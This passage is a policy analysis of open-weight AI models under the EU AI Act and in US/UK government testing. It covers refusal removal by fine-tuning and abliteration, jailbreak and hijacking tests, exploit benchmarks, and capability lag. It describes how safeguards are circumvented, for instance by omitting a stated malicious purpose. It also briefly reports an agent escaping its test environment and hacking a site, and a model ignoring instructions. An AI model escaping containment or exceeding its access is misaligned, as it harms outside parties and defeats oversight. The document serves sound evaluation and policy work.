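If that version stays below the dangerous level, the company can publish the model, and it hardly matters how long the refusals last. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. A provider's safety margin must still cover gains in the model's ability after the assessment.

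If the version without refusals is above the dangerous level, the company needs a safeguard that still works after the refusals are removed. A filter supplied with the download isn't enough. Filtering the training data is first on the Code's list of possible mitigations, although the Code's example is data that teaches bad behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues make filtering the training data the most promising choice for biology. Nobody has shown that it works for hacking, so there the company would probably have to keep the weights private or train a less capable model.

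The timing of the Model Report is a weakness. A company normally gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but may send the full version up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company sends an interim report that justifies the release but need not contain the test results. If officials later find a serious flaw in those results, they can still ask the company to restrict access to a closed model, but people will have had three weeks to copy the files of an open-weight one. The chairs could have limited the extension to closed releases.

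### Whether the Code ever tells a company not to publish

The Code does not explicitly ban publishing weights, but it implies a ban in some cases. Under Measure 4.2, companies "will only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must act to reduce the risks, and the first option listed is to keep the model off the market.

Measure 5.1 is more specific about weights. It lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation, which can mean "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The word "initially" suggests delaying the release of the weights rather than withholding them permanently. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not make the model's refusals harder to remove once the company publishes the weights.

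Together, these measures suggest fairly clearly that a company following the Code should not publish a model's weights if people who have them can remove the model's safeguards and the model would pose an unacceptable risk without those safeguards. The company could still offer the model through its own servers. Neither NTIA nor the International AI Safety Report went this far, though the latter advised developers to evaluate the risks before release.

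Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how often the conclusion applies depends on the companies. The Code limits this freedom by requiring that the levels of ability be measurable, that at least one be higher than the model has yet reached, and that the company justify them to the AI Office. A company that wanted to publish its model's weights could still set the dangerous level just above what the model can do, and officials would have to show that the level was wrong.

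### Comparison with models already on the market

The Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which is the nearest thing in it to NTIA's test of marginal risk. The company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one that has either completed the full assessment or been on the market since before 10 July 2025. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions in Appendix 2.2:

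1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in the models' characteristics, including their safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

A company with a qualifying model doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release.

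The third condition is important for open weights because the loss of filters and account bans counts as a difference, as it did in the second draft. A company that publishes the weights of a model it used to keep closed therefore can't treat the closed version as a suitable reference. It needs the outside evaluators unless it searched early and couldn't find qualified ones.

An existing open-weight model would be a better reference because its safeguards are just as easy to remove, but the company has to know enough about it. If another developer made the model, the company must have all the information it would need for a full assessment, not just the weights.

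As in other tests of marginal risk, the baseline can shift, and reference models from before July 2025 make this worse. The European Commission's text requires only that there be no reasonable grounds to believe that these models' risks are unacceptable, even if nobody has assessed them. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or to complete the assessment it skipped. Copies of an open-weight model would remain in circulation during those months and afterwards.

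### Duties after release

Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor their models after release. Its eleven examples of monitoring still include the ones from the third draft that suit open weights, such as watching software repositories and public forums, but the Code doesn't mention "uncensored" copies. Unlike the third draft, the measure doesn't require companies, as a last resort, to seek missing information from licensees.

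Under the glossary, this monitoring ends when the company retires the model from the market, even though people can keep running copies of an open-weight model.

Companies must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights already gives evaluators the ordinary version, but also publishing the version without refusals would save attackers the work of making it. The Code lets companies provide that version through an online interface or on hardware they control.

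A company must update its Model Report if events undermine its reasons for release. For example, if it had argued that nobody could cheaply restore knowledge it had filtered out, and researchers then published a cheap way to do so, it would have to reassess the model. It could change its plans for the next model or stop offering the current one for download. Measure 4.2 also lists recall, without the exception for openly released models that appeared in parts of the second and third drafts.

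The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. The report should eventually cover the inputs used and any "circumventions" of safeguards, though a company may record that it lacks this information. The Code doesn't directly address whether an incident involving an altered copy counts. Such an incident probably does count, because the glossary defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards and "use" to include use by other people.

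As in the drafts, companies can stop protecting a model's weights from theft once they publish them. The European Commission's text also exempts any closed model that is less capable than an open-weight model already available, on the reasonable assumption that a thief would gain little from stealing it. A very capable open-weight release can therefore end the security duties for many closed models.

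### Who answers for an altered model

Under the Act, the person who removes a model's safeguards will rarely be its provider. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing. A hobbyist who posts an uncensored model anonymously may fall outside this definition because they aren't engaged in commercial activity. The European Commission treats whoever developed the model and uploaded it as the provider, not the website that hosts the files.

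Under a further test in the guidelines, someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

Suppose a dense model has 10^11 (100 billion) parameters and was trained on 5 × 10^13 (50 trillion) tokens. By the formula above, training took 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, so the model is presumptively one with systemic risk. One third of that compute is 10^25 operations. Suppose someone then removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens. This is a generous estimate, since Zhan and colleagues needed only 340 examples for GPT-4.

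| Work on the model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10^25 |
| Threshold if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure | 5.6 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 10^7 | 6 × 10^18 |

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than a million. Using a larger model makes no difference, because the number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. To reach the threshold, a modifier has to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The heaviest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Abliteration edits the weights without ordinary training, so it would count for almost nothing toward the threshold.

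Some of the most capable open-weight models use only part of their parameters for each token. The formula in the guidelines isn't meant for these non-dense models, but the guidelines' general method is to count the operations that training performs. For such a model, the calculation would use the number of active parameters, and the result would be much the same.

The one-third figure measures how much computing went into a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Someone who uses little computing to strip the refusals from a very dangerous model probably does not become its provider. In its guidelines, the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, and its FAQ states with no caveat that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. The Commission could still argue that such a person had become the provider, because the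 figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A high threshold makes sense because anyone who becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk takes on all the duties of Article 55, which would be absurd for a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes. A separate rule for modifications intended to weaken safeguards could have covered deliberate removal without burdening the clinic. The chairs had tried a similar rule in their third draft for companies reusing a risk analysis.

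In practice, the original developer is responsible for addressing the removal of safeguards in advance. The European Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible for their changes because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the risk. By the same logic, the original provider is responsible for changes it can foresee, and the removal of refusals is easy to foresee. Once someone has made an altered copy, probably nobody has duties specific to that copy under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The guidelines don't cover other laws, so a person who uses the copy to commit a crime can still be prosecuted.

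If a customer instead removes safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service, the company would probably count as having made the modification, because the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made it. The company would then have to treat the altered version as part of its own model.

### Signing and refusing

Meta, which publishes the Llama models, refused to sign the Code, according to PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines and meta wont sign code of practice*. Article 55 still applies to Meta. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. The European Commission warned that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about what they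 do.

The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce any fine to reflect the commitments they have kept. A signatory that publishes weights will therefore have to explain how its safeguards meet Measure 5.1. A company that hasn't signed could argue that Article 55 doesn't mention fine-tuning attacks, but it would still have to show that it had dealt with the risk they create.

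Developers outside Europe have the same duties if they place a model on the EU market. They can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that firm as the model's provider, and it would take on duties it probably couldn't fulfil. For an open-weight model, such an exclusion deters law-abiding businesses but does little to stop anyone else, since the files can still reach people in Europe.

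### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and request further safeguards or a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million.

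These powers work better on closed models than on open ones. Officials can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's help, and can remove its refusals to see what it will do. But if they find an unacceptable risk, an order to recall the model would affect only the copies that the developer controls. The most useful time to intervene is before release, but the unit that evaluates models is small, with 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

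The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. Among so many companies, some probably publish open weights, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

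The best-known case so far concerns the conduct of AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, describes requests to the two companies after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also notes. None of the reported actions concerns the release of open weights or the removal of safeguards, so nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will read "sufficiently robust".

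Before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postpones the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, which the AI Office began enforcing in August as planned.

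Another part of the Omnibus may affect altered models more directly. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. People often make such material with altered open-weight image generators, most of which are far too small to count as systemic risks. Because the ban applies to AI systems rather than models, it should reach a website that offers one of these generators as a service more easily than a person who only posts the weights.

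## US and UK government tests of Chinese open-weight models

American and British officials have published tests of several Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the same department as NTIA. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department and has tracked the hacking abilities of advanced models since 2023.

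The two institutes mostly measure what a model can do, and sometimes how readily it refuses. Both accept that anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, but as of August 2026 neither had reported testing a Chinese model with its refusals removed.

### The first evaluations

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It found that agents (models that carry out tasks using tools such as email) built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on an American model. This is called hijacking, in which an attacker harms the user by planting instructions in something the agent reads and then obeys. It differs from removing safeguards, which people do deliberately to their own copy of a model.

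The DeepSeek models were also much weaker at hacking. The best of the three scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent. CAISI repeated those scores in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, carried out in November 2025 and published in December. CAISI reported no test of that model's safeguards, though it did measure censorship and found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points. It also reported no safeguard test for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose abilities and running costs it measured in April 2026.

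### Thirty requests and ten exploits

CAISI tested safeguards more thoroughly in GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai, the Beijing company that worked with Concordia AI on a risk management framework for open weights, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and CAISI published it with a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

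CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

For the first test of GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering attack planning, writing malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because a request to probe a network, for example, could otherwise come from a security consultant. CAISI first submitted the requests unaltered, then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and selected the most effective one for each model. AI graders recorded how often the model complied fully. They also scored how much relevant detail its answers contained, because a jailbroken model may stop refusing but still produce nothing useful.

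GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. With so few requests, one changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. Z.ai could also have known about the jailbreaks and trained the model against them. CAISI used software to search for hijacking attacks tailored to each model, but it reported no such search for jailbreaks. A determined user might therefore get further with prompts alone than CAISI did.

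The second test used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a faulty version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. Criminals do something similar when they study a published fix to attack people who haven't installed it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten of these tasks, with up to 300 messages for each, to count how many messages passed before the model refused, and it never did.

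GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond more to a stated malicious purpose than to the task itself. CAISI concluded that they don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request isn't framed as malicious. Someone who wants a working exploit can therefore leave out the reason, without needing to fine-tune or abliterate the model.

GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. Its answers were also more detailed than the American models' answers. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a correct one. The test therefore doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a weapon.

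### What a lower bound leaves out

CAISI wrote that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", meaning when people run the model on machines they control, however well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. It called its results a "lower bound" on the ease of misuse because it had tested the safeguards only with prompts, and other people could use abliteration. In an appendix, it said it had not tested any version with the model-level safeguards removed.

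GLM-5.2 already complied fully with the exploit tasks, so removing its refusals could hardly increase its compliance, and CAISI's result probably holds for altered copies too. The result for the 30 malicious requests is a much less informative lower bound, because GLM-5.2 complied with few of them and an altered copy might comply with nearly all. The better a model's refusals work, the less officials can learn from this kind of test about what the model will do once someone removes them.

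Evidence on that has come from outside these assessments. In a July 2026 pilot by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, two altered open-weight models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of its requests.

CAISI's tests don't show how much time and money it takes to remove the refusals from a model the size of GLM-5.2. They also don't show whether the altered model would remain as capable, since abliteration can damage a model. If it seriously damaged GLM-5.2, officials would have some reason to worry less.

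The most important gap is in biology, where CAISI's test can't distinguish questions GLM-5.2 refuses to answer from questions it is unable to answer. Refusals hid much of gpt-oss's biology knowledge until OpenAI's team removed them. They may hide less of GLM-5.2's, since it already answers many sensitive questions. Officials would also want to know what GLM-5.2 could do after further training on biology or hacking, the second alteration OpenAI tried.

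CAISI could have looked into some of this, because it had the weights on its own servers. Abliteration needs no training data, though doing it well on a very large model may take some skill. CAISI could also have searched Hugging Face for a copy that someone else had altered. Officials arguably should not publish instructions for removing safeguards, but CAISI could have left those out and reported only the altered model's scores. It gave no reason for omitting the test.

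### Closed models with their filters off

The only safeguards CAISI switched off were system-level ones, such as filters, on the American closed models. It switched them off for the tests of ability and left the filters on for the tests of safeguards. The table shows the arrangement CAISI described.

| | American closed models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability | Filters off, refusal training in place | Refusal training in place |
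| Tests of safeguards | Filters on, refusal training in place | No filters added, refusal training in place |

The filters were switched off to find out how capable the closed models are. If a filter blocks a model halfway through building an exploit, the model's score reflects the filter as well as its skill. With the filters off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, some way behind the best American models.

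These scores don't show which model is most useful to a criminal. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 per cent with its filters off, but a criminal with an ordinary account can't switch them off. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the same model that scored 21.4 per cent, and can then alter it. The comparison closest to real misuse would be between a closed model with all its safeguards and an open-weight model with none. CAISI tested a closed model with all its safeguards, but didn't test an open-weight model without any.

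Switching off a filter shows what a model does when nothing intercepts its answers. It doesn't test tamper resistance, because it leaves the refusal training in the weights. The American models also kept their refusal training, so refusals may have lowered their scores slightly too.

CAISI ran its safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 without added filters, to match how people would deploy the model on their own machines. This was sensible, and the same reasoning would support testing a copy with its refusals removed. The tests in effect assume an owner who installs no filter and leaves the model's training unchanged. That fits a careless business, but an attacker would likely alter the training too.

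CAISI's results are useful as they stand to a business choosing a model for its customer-service software. It would want to know that GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks in the test, and that it answers more biology questions than American models do. The business has no reason to remove the model's refusals, so it will probably get roughly the behaviour that CAISI measured.

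### Kimi K3, four days before its weights were due

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 23 July. This was closer to what NTIA had wanted than the GLM-5.2 assessment was, because it gave defenders some warning, though only four days, before anyone could download the model.

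ExploitBench was one of two tests the institutes ran. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on it, above GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the most serious level, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

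The second test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the attack. AISI and CAISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5.

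Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real network because nobody is defending it, the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end.

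One success in ten attempts is a rough measure of reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Someone running their own copy of the model can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing.

UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either task. This finding was for the model as Moonshot offered it, with its refusal training intact, so removing the refusals would have made little difference to these results, as with GLM-5.2. The institutes didn't give Kimi K3 the 30 overtly malicious requests or any biology questions, so the assessment doesn't show how removing refusals would affect its responses to other kinds of request.

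The testers couldn't have downloaded and altered Kimi K3 before 23 July because the weights weren't public. They described the assessment as preliminary and said the way the model was hosted had limited the tests they could run. They updated the assessment on 12 August, after the planned release date, but still reported no test of an altered copy. AISI had separately said that it would run its fuller set of cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were released.

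GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differs between the two assessments. CAISI's own report gives 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gives 24 per cent, which The Decoder reports more exactly as 24.4. Neither assessment explains the difference, which is more than three times that standard error. For its own report, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in the testing software it normally uses, and a change in that setup or in the number of messages allowed could be responsible. Kimi K3 scores higher than GLM-5.2 on either figure, but the discrepancy is a good reason to compare scores only within one assessment.

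The Decoder offers a possible explanation for Kimi K3 doing worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable (distillation). Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of such work. If this is right, Kimi K3 lacks some hacking skills, and removing its refusals wouldn't supply them. The test results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since a model can be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

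### Measuring the capability lag

NTIA had asked the government to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and both institutes now do so. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, according to unpublished tests AISI ran at the time.

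AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model whose results are closest to the open model's, and counts the months between their releases. It used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every exercise. The second was a set of simulated networks, such as The Last Ones.

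On the short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. These gaps are the two ends of AISI's range. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer test networks than exercises, and because a model that stops partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

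The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model AISI tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short exercises, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models.

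CAISI uses a statistical model borrowed from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who have sat different papers. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that model *i* succeeds at task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like the one used to rank chess players, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

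CAISI puts every model on one scale, so it can see when American models reached the level that a Chinese model has just attained. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own published results had implied a lag of only about two months. The eight-month figure is more believable because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of them weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have tuned its model to those.

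The lag estimates so far are as follows. For GLM-5.2, CAISI named closed models with similar results, and the lag is the time between their releases and that of GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking exercises | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
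| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking exercises | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes' results agree closely where they measured the same thing. Both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Their results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ more, probably because they chose different subjects to test. CAISI combined results from five subjects, only one of which was hacking, and used a single benchmark to measure it.

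A lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, matched that first success about three months later, completing the attack once in July. It was much less reliable than the best closed models, two of which completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. An official worried about a single successful attack might use the three-month figure, but would expect open-weight models to take longer to match the reliability of closed ones.

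The past lag may not predict future lags. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It also said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. An attacker who fine-tuned one for hacking might get better results than AISI did.

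Refusals barely affected AISI's measurements. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined an exercise, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times, without a jailbreak or any change to the weights. It added that refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights, and that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The lag of four to seven months is therefore probably similar for models altered to remove refusals, at least in hacking. AISI warned against applying the estimate to other subjects. Neither institute has published a comparable estimate for biology, where models refuse more often.

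The lower prices of open-weight models make a short lag more serious. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, though this won't help if it always gets stuck in the same place. People who host an altered copy themselves would pay for computing instead, which could cost more or less.

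### Tests since August 2026

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, attracted more attention than any of these. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It is unclear whether CAISI tested a copy with the refusals removed this time.

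Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found in their own tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights, so the techniques used on both were presumably prompts or something similar, which would make these rates another lower bound. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, the result suggests that whatever Z.ai did during the two-week delay did not make the safeguards strong, even against people who don't edit the weights.

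Other testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

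The lag does not appear to have shrunk further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. This gap is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but Epoch AI and AISI use different tasks, so it doesn't prove that the lag has grown.

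Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The company said it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This could protect the public better than refusal training, but Moonshot made the change to a finished model, and researchers have repeatedly restored knowledge that developers tried to remove at that stage. A government tester could fine-tune the model on exploit-writing and measure how quickly the skill returns. Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have published such a test.

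Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no route that the designers planted. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it cautioned that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. If an open-weight model reaches the same level, officials won't be able to offer that reassurance, because whoever downloads it will decide which safeguards stay on.

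## US and Chinese policy on open weights since 2025

Since 2025, the United States and China have both encouraged open-weight models, mostly for economic and strategic reasons. Neither is known to have stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights. In June 2026, American officials cut off access to two of the most capable closed models after warnings that people could bypass their safeguards. They had no comparable way to restrict a Chinese model that anyone could download.

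### From regulation to promotion

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. Another law firm, Linklaters, took this as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation. The revocation also ended the order's definition of dangerous models, which had applied whether or not a model had safeguards.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which favoured open-weight models. The plan said that start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately, and that American models might become the standard abroad. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights. A year earlier, NTIA had advised the government to monitor risks and keep the option of restrictions; the plan gave it the job of helping smaller businesses adopt open models.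 The plan also asked CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks, which continued some of the monitoring NTIA wanted.

Other federal support has followed. The Department of Energy runs a Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to build on this initiative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

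### A review that reportedly leaves out open weights

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose which partners get early access, partly so that critical infrastructure is better defended before wider release.

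The order doesn't mention open weights or the removal of safeguards. Its test covers only hacking, whereas Biden's definition also covered weapons and escape from human control. The section on the review also bars its use as authority to require a licence for publishing or releasing a model.

The reported exemption for open weights comes from a separate framework that explains how the review will work. Officials went through it with AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" a document to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know about the exemption only from people who spoke anonymously.

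| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The review is voluntary and gives the government up to 30 days' access | Text of the order |
| The order creates no compulsory licence for releasing models | Text of the order |
| Only closed models can be "covered" | Unnamed sources |
| American open-weight models are exempt | Unnamed sources |
| Officials may add open-weight models later | Unnamed sources |

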